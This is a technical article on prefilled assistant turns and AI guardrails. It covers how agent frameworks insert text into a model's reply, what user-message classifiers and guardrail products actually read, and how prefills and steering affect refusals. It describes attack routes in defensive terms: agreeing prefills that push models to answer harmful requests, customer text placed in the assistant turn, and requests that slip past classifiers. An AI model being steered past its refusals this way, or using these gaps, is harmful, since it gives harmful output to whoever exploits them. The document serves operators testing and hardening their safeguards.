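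The reasoning itself already had some protection. The API returns an error if the client edits, reorders or partly removes the thinking blocks in the latest assistant message. By default, newer models return each block with an empty text field and an encrypted signature. The server rebuilds the original reasoning from the signature and, as Anthropic explains, ignores anything the client writes in the empty field. A caller therefore can't supply invented reasoning to Claude the way DeepSeek's `reasoning_content` field allows. However, callers were still able to keep a genuine block and change everything around it.

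According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the new check is mainly meant to prevent distillation, which here means using Claude's output to train another model without permission. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The page describes this as a common technique in large campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's technical documentation adds a purpose more relevant to prefills, which is to keep reasoning that Claude produced under one set of instructions from being reused under another, possibly hostile, set.

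When the client sends back a thinking block, the API uses the block's signature to check that the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude wrote it. Thinking blocks aren't part of this comparison, but each one records the block before it. The client can therefore remove blocks from the start of the history, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

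The documentation of September 2026 lists which changes the check detects. The main ones are these:

| What the client does between two requests | Result for later thinking blocks |
|---|---|
| Adds new messages at the end | Valid |
| Changes a setting outside the system prompt, tools and messages, such as the maximum answer length | Valid |
| Removes all thinking blocks up to some point in the history | Valid |
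| Lets Anthropic's server summarise or clear older content | Valid |
| Edits, reorders or deletes an earlier message, including an assistant message | Invalid |
| Changes the main system prompt | Invalid |
| Adds, removes, renames or edits an ordinary tool | Invalid |
| Links to an image or document whose contents have since changed | Invalid |
| Removes a thinking block from the middle and keeps later ones | Invalid |

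Some applications connect Claude to an outside server that supplies a list of tools, and that list may change during a conversation. Such a change counts as an edit for blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, but not for blocks from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

By default, the API returns a 400 error for an invalid block. A developer can instead configure it to drop the affected blocks, so the request succeeds and the model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure, because the model may then need many more tokens. The batch API drops the blocks by default.

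Coverage depends on the model and on the age of the account. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the start of the check on 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1. By December it applied as follows, on Anthropic's own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft:

| Model | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked |
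| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked by default |

Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts because it found the most distillation-related abuse there, and extended it to every account with the release of the 5.2 models in November. The owner of an older account can opt in on a model such as Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request from such an account gets the error only if it sets the relevant field to "error". OpenRouter warns that, for requests sent through its router, enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on the provider serving the request, and that providers that don't yet enforce the check may start to.

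Thinking blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the 5.2 models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If another account sends one, the API drops the block and still answers the request. This makes it harder to move saved conversations to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one, and helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing its reasoning.

None of this proves that Claude wrote the assistant messages in a conversation, because the check applies only to thinking blocks and a client can leave them out. Anthropic openly allows developers who shorten a long conversation to remove every thinking block from the turns they keep, while leaving the visible text and tool calls in place. An invented history has the same form. A caller who can't prefill Claude's next answer can therefore still write all the earlier ones, and a safeguard that reads only the latest user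 message won't examine them.

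## How do agent frameworks write part of the model's reply?

Many agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents on top of a language model, put their own text in the assistant's turn. They do this to set the format of an answer, guide a choice between tools, resume an interrupted answer or restore an earlier conversation. People who use the finished product usually can't see this, and some first noticed it when they got an error message after Claude 4.6 stopped accepting prefills.

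### An opening brace or tag

MemberJunction's *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide* describes a framework that stores a prefill with each saved prompt. If a developer enters an opening brace as the prefill, the framework adds it to every request that uses the prompt. An opening tag such as `<summary>` would work the same way.

Another template in the guide starts the reply with the opening mark of a JSON code block and uses the closing mark as a stop sequence, which is text that ends generation when the model produces it. The program therefore receives only the JSON. Without the prefill, the model may write an introduction before opening the code block itself. The opening mark then matches the stop sequence, and the program receives only the introduction. To avoid this, MemberJunction omits the stop sequence when its settings list a model as lacking prefill support.

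The framework can turn the same saved prompt into different requests, depending on the provider. For providers such as Mistral and Groq, it sends a real prefill. For OpenAI and Gemini, it drops the prefill by default, although a developer can have it add a system instruction telling the model to begin its reply with that exact text. An operator therefore needs to know both the prompt and the provider to tell how the answer will start.

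### A stub before a choice

Some agents work in labelled steps, with "Thought:" before their reasoning and "Action:" before the name of a tool. A developer can write the next label and let the model fill in the rest. The model reasons first if the label is "Thought:" and picks a tool immediately if it is "Action:".

The 2024 edition of a tutorial for Guidance, a Python library that mixes fixed and generated text, contains a similar stub. The program writes the user's question, a sentence announcing a choice and the label "Choice:", after which the model can only produce SEARCH or RESPOND. If the model produces SEARCH, the program writes the entire answer, which tells the user to google it. Otherwise, the program writes "A:" and the model continues.

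The whole exchange in that example is one string without roles, so a safeguard that looks for messages labelled "user" would find nothing to check. If a developer sent the same string as a user message, the chat template would close the user's turn after "Thought:". The label would then be part of the request rather than a prefill, and a classifier on the user message would read it. The word "Thought:" in a template therefore doesn't show whether the agent uses a prefill.

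### Fixed text between generated slots

A program can also return to fixed text after the model has started writing. In Guidance's *Chat dialog*, the user asks for help with a goal such as reading more books. The program has the model suggest five ways to do it, then asks for the pros and cons of each and a final choice in the form "Best=X". The assistant's turn has three parts:

- a slot of up to 600 tokens for the pros and cons, which ends if the model reaches "Best="
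- the fixed text "Best=", which the program writes
- a second slot, in which the model can produce only digits

The program adds the fixed text whatever the first slot contains. If the model declined to compare the options, "Best=" would still follow and the model would have to give a number. This is harmless when the question is about reading habits, but the same kind of template can make a model answer after it has already written a refusal.

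The next request is a user message that restates the goal and gives the chosen option after the words "Here is my plan:". The model wrote that plan, so a classifier on the user message processes text the user never typed.

As of 2025, SGLang has its own programming language for templates like these. SGLang and Guidance both work best when the developer runs the model, because the program then controls the whole token sequence. The 2026 edition of Guidance's tutorial lists full support for constrained generation with llama.cpp, but only JSON generation with OpenAI's remote models.

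### Resuming an answer and replaying old ones

Aider, a coding assistant for the terminal, uses prefills to get around the limit on answer length. According to Aider's *Infinite output*, when the model reaches the limit, the program sends another request with the partial answer as a prefill, and it can repeat this many times. Joining the pieces takes some guesswork, though *Infinite output* describes it as fairly reliable. The prefill can run to thousands of tokens, nearly all written by the model.

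Aider's list of models that support prefill still includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic rejects prefills for that model. LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers one interface, similarly records support as a yes-or-no value for each model. Its *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* page tells developers to check that value. Such lists can include models that reject prefills or omit models that accept them, so a test request is better evidence.

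Frameworks also rebuild earlier turns of a conversation. In one of Guidance's examples, two agents talk to each other. Before each reply, the program replays the last few turns, with the agent's own lines in the assistant role and the other agent's lines in the user role. The same sentence is therefore an assistant message in one agent's history and a user message in the other's.

Replayed turns aren't prefills, because the template closes them, but they can also attribute someone else's words to the model. Example code from AG2, another agent framework, loops over the stored messages and puts those labelled "user" in user blocks and all others in assistant blocks. If the history contained a message with the tool role, such as the text of a web page, the loop would label it as the model's own output. The example shows how ordinary code could put outside text in the assistant role, but it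 isn't a report of an attack.

### What broke after Claude 4.6

Both accidental and deliberate prefills trigger Anthropic's error, so the resulting bug reports and code changes show where trailing assistant messages come from.

Some developers affected by the removal of prefilling knew they were using it. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by ProAndMax, describes code that began answers with the start of a JSON object and suddenly failed, and notes that such prefills may be scattered across a codebase.

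In other software the message was a by-product:

| Software | What it is | When a trailing assistant message appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agno | Agent framework | During the framework's reasoning stage |
| Drupal | Website software with an AI module | When one agent hands a conversation to another |
| Mastra | Agent framework | When an agent asks for structured output after an assistant turn |
| Google Antigravity | Coding application | During long tasks or when creating a file, according to users |

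Some failures came with no clear error. Agno reported silent failures and malformed requests, and Drupal's *Issue #3607044* describes users seeing only "Something went wrong".

Antigravity's users had the least involvement with prefills. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who had sent a long project brief lost 130 credits when Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped mid-task with the prefill error. The user suspected that Antigravity had added an incomplete assistant message to the history. *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model* includes a log from 28 May 2026. Ordinary chat worked, but creating a file failed with Claude and succeeded with Gemini. Another user reported that an update had solved the problem, but a log from 20 June in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* contains the same error. *Account-specific "assistant message prefill" HTTP 400 error in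 Antigravity IDE* links the error to one Google account, as the user's other accounts worked on the same computer. The causes given in these threads are users' guesses, so an explanation from Google would help.

People who had only changed models also got the error. In *Discourse AI*, a user of a forum's AI bot asks why Claude 4.6 returns it when Claude 4.5 had worked well. The 4.5 models accept prefills, so some of these products had probably been sending them by accident for months without anyone having a reason to notice.

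These forum threads and code changes show that an operator can't rule out prefills by asking whether anyone on the team chose to use them. But they come from people who ran into trouble, so we can't use them to estimate what share of applications send a trailing assistant message.

### How the repairs change what a guardrail reads

The usual fix is to add a short user message at the end of the conversation. Agno does this automatically for Claude 4.6 and later, with "continue" as the default text (*Anthropic Append Trailing User Message*). Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, adds a single full stop, described in its code as a "language-neutral no-op user turn". LiveKit, also for voice agents, adds a trailing user message for the same models as Agno. The proposed Drupal fix adds "Continue."

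In an example from Agno's *LiteLLM Append Trailing User Message*, the user asks for 15 + 27 and the stored assistant message is "I will add the two numbers." Agno then adds the user message "continue". This removes the prefill, because the assistant message is now finished and Claude writes its answer from the first token, so it can open with a refusal. But a guardrail that checks only the latest user message now checks the word "continue" and misses the question about 15 + 27, which is two messages earlier.

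Whether this matters depends on where the guardrail runs. If it checks the user's message when the application receives it, the repair happens afterward and doesn't affect the check. If it runs in a proxy between the framework and the model, it receives the repaired list. The table compares the repairs for a guardrail in such a proxy. The comparison is inferred from the order of the messages, not tested.

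| Repair | What the latest user message contains | Where the former prefill goes |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a model that accepts prefills | The original request | The start of the answer |
| Add a user message (Agno, Pipecat, LiveKit, Drupal) | Usually "continue" or a full stop | A finished assistant message |
| Move the prefill into an instruction (anthropic-compat, optional in MemberJunction) | The original request | The system prompt |
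| Quote the broken-off answer (Anthropic's advice) | The end of the partial answer and a request to go on | The user message |
| Send the original request again (Anthropic's alternative) | The original request | Nowhere |

The gap is small if the server stores the conversation and the application checked the original request when the user first sent it. It is larger when a client sends the whole history at once, because the guardrail may never have checked the earlier messages.

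ProAndMax's anthropic-compat wrapper keeps the original request in the latest user message and turns the trailing assistant message into a system instruction to start the response with that exact text. ProAndMax states that the output is the same as before, but the model can decline to follow an instruction, which it could not do with a prefill. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a fixed brace. If the prefill contains outside text, however, the wrapper gives that text the authority of an operator instruction. Trigger.dev, a service for running agents, warns developers in its documentation that text they inject with the system role has the same authority as the system prompt, so it should be context that the agent ought to believe.

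When the model's API rejects a request, Mastra's *PrefillErrorHandler* adds a reminder containing "continue" and retries once. The reminder stays in the raw history, but the standard user interface hides it, so someone auditing a conversation there won't see everything the model received. Pipecat adds a full stop to a converted copy of the conversation and leaves the stored version unchanged, which makes the addition even harder to find afterwards.

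When Pipecat converts messages for Claude, it also gives the user role to tool results and any system message after the first, and it merges neighbouring messages that share a role. A guardrail placed after this step may receive a "user message" that combines the user's text with a tool result and an instruction from the developer.

Repairs that alter the system prompt can also cause a request to fail Anthropic's check on returned reasoning. If the wrapper adds a different instruction for each answer, the system prompt no longer matches the one Claude had when it wrote its earlier thinking blocks. Where the check applies, the API would reject the request by default. Anthropic advises developers to keep conversations append-only and to send new instructions as mid-conversation system messages.

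### Constant and variable openings

The safety of all these patterns depends on whether the text in the assistant's turn is constant. A brace, the label "Choice:" and the text "Best=" are the same in every request, so no customer or web page can change them. A template that inserts a name, a search result or a stored message is only as trustworthy as whoever wrote that text.

A variable with a short list of permitted values is nearly as safe as a constant. If a template inserts a language code and the server accepts only "en", "fr" and "de", an outsider can only choose among three openings for the reply. Even short free text is riskier, because a few words can be enough to weaken a refusal.

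Partial answers are also variable, although they look safe because the model wrote them. They can be trusted only if the server stores the text and sends it back unchanged.

A template in MemberJunction's guide shows why constant text still needs checking. It opens with a cheerful agreement to help and then starts a block of SQL, the language for querying databases. Outsiders can't change this opening, but it precedes the answer to every request, so even the reply to a harmful request begins by agreeing to help. The SQL block probably limits the harm, much as announcing a poem did in Kwon's test. Operators should still run their existing refusal tests with such an opening, and drop it if a brace is enough.

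Someone also has to be able to edit the constant prefill. MemberJunction stores it in a database field with no practical length limit, so anyone with permission to change that record can write the opening of every answer generated from the prompt.

### A support-ticket agent, span by span

Suppose a company's agent summarises support tickets using a self-hosted model whose server continues a trailing assistant message. A customer enters a title and a description on a web form. The developer wants JSON containing the exact title, so the code copies the title into the start of the reply and leaves the model to write the summary. A classifier checks the latest user message before generation.

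| Text, in order | Role | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise each ticket in one sentence." | System | Operator |
| "Ticket:" | User | Operator's code |
| "The second-floor printer has shown as offline since the update." | User | Customer |
| `{"title": "` | Assistant | Operator's code |
| **Printer offline since Tuesday** | Assistant | **Customer** |
| `", "summary": "` | Assistant | Operator's code |
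| The summary and the closing brace | Assistant | Model |

The classifier checks the word "Ticket:" and the description but not the title, which is the only outside text in the request that goes unchecked. If the company also creates tickets from email, with the subject line as the title, anyone who knows the support address can put text in the assistant's turn.

The code should at least encode the title as a JSON string. Otherwise a quotation mark in the title could end the field early and let the customer write the fields that follow. Encoding keeps the title inside its field but doesn't change its words, and the model still reads them as part of its own answer. The fixed text after the title may make the model more likely to return to an ordinary summary, though how much more likely would depend on the model.

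Repeating the title in the user message would let the classifier read it and catch it if it is harmful in itself. This wouldn't help much with a title that is harmful only at the start of the model's reply. For example, a phrase agreeing to help is harmless in a ticket, but it can steer the model toward complying when the reply begins with it.

The potential harm depends on how the summary is used. If only support staff read it, a customer can probably do little more than make it misleading. If the agent also drafts replies to customers or passes its output to a tool, the customer has more to gain.

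Suppose the company moves the agent to a newer Claude model, and the requests start to fail. A framework that adds "continue" would fix the error, but it would also turn the opening into a finished assistant message that still contains the customer's title. If the classifier runs after the framework, it would read only "continue" and miss the description as well. The anthropic-compat wrapper would let the classifier keep reading the description, but it would move the title into the system prompt, among the operator's instructions.

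The developer can avoid this by leaving the title out of the reply. The server already has the title and can add it to the finished JSON with ordinary code. If the model needs the title to write a good summary, the developer can put it in the user message with the description, where the classifier reads both. To control the format, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, which restrict the answer to fields the developer defines.

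## What does a classifier on the user message catch, and what does it miss?

A classifier on the user message can still stop a harmful request that comes with a prefill, provided the request itself is in the text the classifier reads. The classifier doesn't read the prefill, so the prefill doesn't change its verdict. (If the classifier is a language model that samples its answers, the verdict may vary from run to run, but not because of the prefill.) When the check runs before generation and the application acts on the verdict, the model never receives a blocked request or the prefill that came with it.

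The same argument works against the operator when the classifier wrongly allows a harmful request, because it will also allow that request with any prefill attached.

### How well a prompt-only check worked in Kwon's test

Kwon's probe is a check of this type. It reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and turns them into a harm score between 0 and 1. Kwon trained it on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The probe flagged every harmful request sent with the agreeing prefill and none of the Alpaca requests.

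On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests that the model complied with after the prefill had an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones. The model almost never refused after the prefill, but the scores indicated harm as strongly as before.

Kwon points out that the 100% figure only measures how well the probe separates AdvBench requests from Alpaca ones. This test is easy because the two sets differ a lot in subject and style. The figure doesn't measure prefill detection, which a prompt-only probe can't do.

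XSTest, another public dataset, is harder. It mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process. Kwon tested the original probe on it, then a probe also trained on a second source of harmful requests. The last column gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

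| Harmful requests used for training | Average score, unsafe prompts | Average score, safe prompts that sound harmful | False alarms on those safe prompts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

The original probe's average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but 0.49 on unsafe prompts that were worded differently. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this suggests that the probe missed many of the latter, although an average score isn't a catch rate. Adding training data raised the scores of safe and unsafe prompts alike and left the AUC almost unchanged, so lowering the threshold would probably have had much the same effect.

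The 12% false-alarm rate applies to prompts written to sound harmful, so the rate on everyday traffic would be lower. False alarms could matter more in a service for nurses or security engineers, whose ordinary questions often sound alarming.

Kwon limits the claim to attacks that act on the answer. Rewriting or encoding the request changes the prompt instead, so a check that reads the prompt may fail.

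### When the telling text is somewhere else

A classifier can also judge the text it receives correctly and still miss a forbidden request, because the part that reveals the request is outside that text. The Amazon Web Services guide *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* has an example guardrail, or safety filter, that blocks the topic of heavy metal music. The table below uses that topic as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden request. Its conversations are invented, and it assumes a classifier that reads only the latest user message.

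| Where "heavy metal" appears | Latest user message | Does the classifier read the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." | Yes |
| Earlier user message | "Now make a playlist of those." | No |
| Earlier assistant message, supplied by the client | "Use the genre you suggested." | No |
| Tool result, such as a shared document | "Make the playlist the document describes." | No |
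| Prefill: "Heavy metal playlist:" | "Create a playlist." | No |

In the last four rows, the classifier correctly allows the text it was given, since "Create a playlist." is harmless. A more accurate classifier would make the same decision, so the operator has to give the classifier more of the conversation.

Only the last row involves a prefill. Moving to an API that rejects prefills would close that route and leave the other three open.

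### When the classifier misses the request

The other failure is an ordinary classifier error, where the request is in the user message but the classifier wrongly allows it. Without a prefill, this error would do little harm because the model would probably refuse the request, but a prefill may lead the model to answer.

Let m be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, and s the model's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests it answers harmfully. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of harmful requests that gets past both safeguards is

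leak = m × s.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. Suppose also that a prefill raises the model's ASR from 1.9% to 65.2%, a pair of rates from research on activation steering. For 10,000 harmful requests, the result is:

| | Without a prefill | With a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the classifier blocks | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Requests it misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed requests the model answers harmfully | 19 | 652 |
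| Leak | 0.19% | 6.5% |

The leak becomes about 34 times larger, although the classifier performs as before. An operator who tracks only the classifier's catch rate wouldn't notice any change. The classifier is still very useful, because without it the model would answer 65.2% of these requests. But to bring the leak back to 0.19%, it would have to catch about 99.7% of harmful requests instead of 90%.

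Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model is no more likely to answer a missed request than any other harmful request. This may not be true, because unusual wording or a mild tone could lead the classifier to miss a request and also lead the model to answer it.

Kwon's work provides some evidence for this. With a weaker prefill than the main one, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the rest. The harm score predicted which requests the model refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer the probe read. The length of the request and its number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. But the sample is small, and the score came from the model's own activations, so a separate classifier might miss different requests.

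Overlap between the requests the classifier misses and those the model would answer can change the leak substantially. Without a prefill, the model would answer 190 of the 10,000 requests if nothing screened them. If all 190 were among the classifier's 1,000 misses, the leak would be 1.9%, ten times the figure in the table. With a prefill, the model would answer 6,520 requests, which could include all 1,000 misses, for a leak of 10%. Overlap raises the leak in both conditions, but in this extreme case the prefill makes it only about five times larger. If the model tended to refuse the requests the classifier missed, the leak would be smaller than the table shows, and could in principle be zero.

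The overlap matters less when the prefill works on almost every request, as it did on Kwon's four small models, because the share of harmful requests that succeed is then close to the classifier's miss rate. Otherwise, it is safer to test the classifier and the model together, with and without a prefill, than to multiply two separately measured rates.

### What guardrail products read by default

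Whether a commercial or open-source guardrail covers only the user message often depends on a setting. The table shows what several products read on the input side. In the table, an assistant message means one sent with the request, including a prefill. The 2025 rows describe that year's versions, so operators should check them against the version they use.

| Product and setup | Assistant messages | Earlier turns | Tool results | As of |
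|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Converse API, no text marked | Yes | Yes | No | 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Converse API, some text marked | Only marked text, for most filters | Only marked text, for most filters | No | 2026 |
| Azure content filters and Prompt Shields, chat requests | No | No | Only for agents, in preview | 2026 |
| Google Model Armor, called directly | Only if the application includes them in the text it sends | Only if included | Only if included | 2026 |
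| Llama Guard | Yes, if the operator passes them | As context | Only if the operator passes them as text | 2025 |
| NeMo Guardrails, built-in input check | No | No | Needs a separate check | 2025 |
| LiteLLM guardrails | Depends on the guardrail attached | Depends on the guardrail | Depends on the guardrail | 2025 |

#### Amazon Bedrock

By default, the guardrail in Bedrock's Converse API checks the text of every message in the conversation. If the developer wraps any part of a message in a field called `guardContent`, the guardrail skips text outside such fields, though some filters, such as the one for banned words, can still check it. AWS suggests using the field to check only the newest message, which turns a check on the whole conversation into a user-message safeguard.

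Marking a tool result wouldn't help, because the guardrail doesn't evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments the model writes for a tool call. A table in the AWS guide lists system prompts as evaluated, but according to a later passage, the guardrail doesn't evaluate a system prompt unless the developer marks it. The guide has no entry for prefills, so the "Yes" in the first row of the table above is based on the general rule for messages and needs to be tested.

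Bedrock can return a trace that shows how much of the text the guardrail checked. In AWS's example, the trace lists 39 guarded characters out of 72 because the developer had marked the 39-character playlist request but not the 33-character instruction before it. Comparing the two numbers is a way to quickly spot signs that some text went unchecked.

In another Bedrock API, InvokeModel, the developer marks text with tags. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the guardrail processes the whole prompt if it has no tags, and only the tagged parts if it does. But the filter for prompt attacks (attempts to get around the model's safety measures or the developer's instructions) doesn't run on InvokeModel requests without tags, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A developer who tags only the user's text to turn that filter on therefore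 also stops the other filters from reading the rest of the prompt. The developer can tag other outside text too, because a prompt can have more than one tagged part.

AWS recommends tagging only the current user input because the guardrail may already have evaluated the conversation history. This reasoning holds if the server stored the history, but not if the client resends it. It also recommends a new random tag name for each request, because a user who knows the name could close the tag early and put text outside the checked part.

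AWS's newer InvokeGuardrailChecks API runs checks separately from the call to the model. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* introduced it in June 2026. An application can choose which messages to check, and which checks to run, at each step of an agent's work. AWS's *Concepts* lists system, user and assistant as the accepted message roles, so an operator can submit a prefill together with the request. The API has no tool role and accepts only text, so the application would have to copy a tool result into one of the three roles. The API returns only scores, and the application has to decide whether to block anything.

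#### Azure

Microsoft applies its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm to the latest user content in chat requests in the classic version of its Foundry service. The optional Prompt Shields, which detect prompt attacks, check the same text. The default check therefore doesn't cover a prefill, any earlier turns, or the original request if a framework has added "continue" after it.

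Prompt Shields can recognise made-up conversation turns typed into a single user message, an attack type that Microsoft lists. But under the rule for chat requests, it would not read the same turns if the client sent them as assistant messages.

Documents get a separate check for hidden instructions if the developer marks them with special delimiters. For tool results, Microsoft offers a check only for agents built with its Foundry Agent Service, and only in preview. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, both guardrails scan for violence, but the agent's has no controls for tools, so violent content in a tool result passes unscanned.

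#### Google Model Armor and API gateways

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history. It also does not decode text in formats such as Base64. The software that calls Model Armor determines what counts as the prompt. Google has built Model Armor into its Gemini service, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes protection for one API method, `generateContent`. Other applications call Model Armor themselves or through a gateway, a program that sits between applications and the model's API.

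One such gateway is Google's Apigee. By default, its policy for screening user prompts takes the text from the last part of the last entry in the conversation, whatever that entry's role, according to Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy*. In an ordinary chat, the last entry is the user's message, but if that message has several parts, the policy reads only the last one.

A trailing assistant message would change what this policy reads. If the conversation ended with a model turn containing only an opening brace, the policy would send the brace to Model Armor and leave out the user's request. The argument that the classifier's input is unchanged wouldn't apply, because the classifier would no longer be reading the user's message. Even if the model didn't support prefills, and the API closed the turn and let the model write a new message, the model would still receive the unscreened request.

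This follows from the documented default and isn't a reported incident. An administrator can test for it by choosing a harmless topic that the Model Armor template blocks and sending the same request twice, once normally and once with a brace in a final model turn. If the second request gets through, the administrator can change the field that specifies where the policy finds the prompt so that it selects the latest user message.

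Kong, another gateway, has a similar default and needs the same test. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin that sends the last chat message to Model Armor unless the administrator chooses otherwise. agentgateway, which connects to Bedrock Guardrails, has a wider default scope. It reads the system prompt and ordinary message text, and the administrator can add the content of tool calls.

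#### Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and LiteLLM

Llama Guard, a family of open-weight classifier models from Meta, can take a whole conversation as input. Under its standard instructions, it classifies only the last user or assistant message and uses the earlier messages as context. If an operator passes it only the user's message, it works as a user-message safeguard. If the operator adds the prefill as a final assistant message, Llama Guard classifies the prefill in the context of the request.

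NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that runs checks, called rails, at different stages of a conversation. The built-in check on user input puts the latest user message into a prompt and has a language model decide whether to allow it. Developers can edit that prompt or add rails for retrieved documents and tools, so two systems that use NeMo may check very different text.

LiteLLM's proxy passes requests to guardrails from many vendors before, during or after the model call. The code that connects a guardrail to the proxy determines which messages it receives, so you can't tell this from the setting for when the guardrail runs.

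#### Settings that flag without blocking

Even a guardrail that checks the right text may not stop the request. Model Armor has a mode that only logs violations, and Google Cloud recommends starting with it while tuning the filters. Azure's guardrails for models can annotate a request without blocking it, and Bedrock's prompt-attack filter has a setting that detects attacks but takes no action. In these modes, even when the guardrail correctly flags a request, the model's own refusal is the only protection before the answer begins. In the earlier calculation, this is equivalent to a classifier miss rate of 100%, so with a prefill the leak would rise from 6.5% to 65.2%.

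## Does steering applied to the user message still work once the answer has begun?

Steering lets the model answer and tries to change what it writes, whereas a classifier can block a request before it reaches the model. Steering therefore has to work even when someone else has written the start of the answer. In tests on small open-weight models, two well-known steering methods often did little against a prefill. A newer method, which corrects the model's activations throughout the prefill and the rest of the answer, prevented nearly all harmful answers.

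### How a change at the user's tokens reaches the answer

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Activation steering adds a second list, the steering vector, to some of these activations. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, write it as

h̃ₜ = hₜ + αv,

where hₜ is the activation at token position t in a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. To find a vector for refusal, researchers typically run the model on the same instructions followed by refusals and by agreement, then take the direction that separates the two sets of activations. The operator chooses the layers, the positions and the strength.

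If the operator steers only the user's tokens, nothing is added directly to the activations of the answer. The change can reach them only through attention. For one attention head, the output at an answer token is

o = Σⱼ wⱼVhⱼ,

where V is a matrix belonging to that head and the weights wⱼ, which sum to 1, show how much the head draws on each token so far. If the weights stay the same, adding αv to every user token changes this output by α(Σ wⱼ)Vv, with the sum taken over the user's tokens only. An answer token that gives 20% of its attention to the user's message therefore receives a fifth of the shift. A prefill adds tokens that compete for that attention, and if the user's share fell to 5%, so would the shift. In a real model, steering also changes the weights, and the process repeats across many heads and layers, so this calculation can't predict the size of the effect.

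Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a related result for a single attention head with the rest of the context held fixed. Under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token produces the same output as adding a token to the prompt. In this limited sense, steering the prompt resembles adding an instruction to it, and an added instruction is weaker than a prefill.

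Steering the prompt can also change the answer's first word, because the model predicts that word at the last token of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu steered only that last token, or five tokens starting with it, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This often had much of the effect of steering the whole answer. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

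A prefill replaces the model's prediction at that position, so steering can't cause a refusal through that prediction. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't establish whether brief steering lasts because of the altered activations or because of the words the model writes next. If it is mostly the words, a prefill would remove much of the benefit. Brief steering also affected how the models formatted a final answer after a stretch of reasoning, but the models had written that reasoning themselves.

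### Steering the prompt and steering the answer

In Kwon's prefill experiments, adding the harm direction to the early part of the answer, including the prefill, restored refusal in a little under half of cases. Kwon also reports that adding it to the prompt "does nothing", but says so in a single sentence and gives no refusal rate.

This is limited evidence about steering the user message, because the model's activations at the prompt already strongly indicated harm and Kwon added more of the same signal. A vector that pushes towards refusal might have a different effect at the same tokens.

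Kwon also compared steering the answer alone with steering every position, using the same direction, layer and strength:

| Positions steered | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48% | 12% |
| Prompt and answer | 58% | 40% |

Steering the prompt as well as the answer raised refusals of harmful requests by 10 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 28. The added steering therefore has an effect, but mostly on requests that should not be refused. According to Kwon, this is because adding the harm direction to a harmless prompt makes it register as harmful.

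Steering only the answer also has a narrow useful range of strengths. At 1.5 times the original strength, the model refused 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones. At twice the original strength, its output broke down.

### What CAST and AlphaSteer read and change

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduces conditional activation steering (CAST), which steers the model only when a condition is met. CAST needs no retraining. Operators can combine several conditions, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything outside a chosen topic.

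CAST's gate measures the cosine similarity between the model's activation and a condition vector, which shows how closely the two point in the same direction. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), whose experiments use the official CAST code, describes this check as running only while the model processes the prompt. If the condition isn't met, the model answers without steering. If it is met, the steering stays on for the entire generation, according to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025). On these accounts, CAST's steering extends beyond the user message to the answer, although the gate checks only the prompt.

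*C-ΔΘ* calls the processing of the prompt the "pre-fill phase". Engineers use this term for the model's first pass over all its input, whether or not anyone has prefilled the answer. The model also processes any assistant prefill in this pass, so whether the gate reads the prefill depends on the implementation.

A version of CAST in *PatchBench* (2026) calculates its condition from the activations of all tokens. If a gate averaged activations over the whole input in this way, a 30-token request would make up less than 6% of the average when followed by a 500-token prefill. The prefill could hide the request from the gate, or trigger the gate if the prefill's text looked harmful. A gate that reads only the request avoids both problems.

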